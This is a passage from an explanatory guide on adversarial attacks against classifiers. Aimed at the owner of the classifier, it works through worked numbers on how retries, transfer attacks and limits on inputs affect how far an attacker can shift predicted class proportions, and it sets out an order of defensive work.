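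Real attacks may carry over between two classifiers much less often than 1 − Δ, which would make randomising more useful. But an attacker who has both sets of weights can look for a change that fools both. In a small test by Sitawarin and colleagues, the owner had four models, each trained against attacks from a different public model. The best way of choosing among them at random gave 73.0% accuracy. A single model trained against all four attacks had between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy, depending on the attack.

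### Why stopping half the attempts may not halve the shift

Adversarial training and smoothing leave some inputs that the attacker can't move to the target class within the distortion limit, however long they try. PubDef and unusual models make transfer attacks succeed less often. Rate limits, hidden scores and noisy answers mostly make each success take more queries or time. Query detectors do the same if they only reject queries, but they can end an attack if the owner also traces it to a person and removes their access.

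Suppose a defence blocks each attempt with probability one half, independently of earlier attempts. An attacker who can retry succeeds on 75% of inputs after two attempts and 94% after four. The average number of attempts per success doubles, but the attacker can still produce the same class mix.

A defence that permanently protects half of the movable inputs is better, but the attacker can concentrate on the rest. The company in the earlier example has 10,000 posts a day, and its classifier labels 3,000 of them as angry. The table is based on a hypothetical attack that can move 90% of angry posts before the defence and 45% afterwards.

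| Attacker's situation | Posts moved before | Posts moved after |
|---|---|---|
| Can alter all 3,000 angry posts, wants to move 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Can alter all 3,000, wants to move 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Can alter only 1,500, wants to move as many as possible | 1,350 | 675 |

The shift halves only in the last case, where the attacker was already using every input whose output could be changed. An attacker with usable inputs left over loses much less. Limiting how many inputs one person can supply or alter may therefore protect as well as making the classifier more robust, and it doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

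### An order of work for the owner

The owner should first measure reach for each kind of access an attacker could plausibly have, using several strong attacks on a few hundred inputs per class. To measure an outsider's reach, the owner should compute the attacks on public models and test them on the real classifier.

The owner can then use these measurements to calculate how far an attacker could shift the class mix, and compare that limit with the point at which a wrong total would do harm. Suppose the clean mix is again 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and the owner would make a harmful mistake if C rose above 40%. People outside the company can alter at most a random third of the inputs. If an attacker with the weights can move 90% of the A and B inputs they alter into C, its share can reach 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 3 = 44%. If transfer attacks move 60%, the limit is 36%.

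Only the attacker with the weights can do serious harm here, so a query detector or PubDef would not solve the problem. The owner can protect the weights better, reduce reach into C to below 75%, or reduce the share of inputs that an outsider can alter to below 28%. Adversarial training might reduce reach enough, but if it lowers accuracy by 8 points, the classifier will mislabel 800 more of every 10,000 inputs even when nobody attacks. Those extra mistakes can also distort the class mix. After choosing any defence, the owner should measure reach again with an attack designed to get around it and recalculate the limit from the result.
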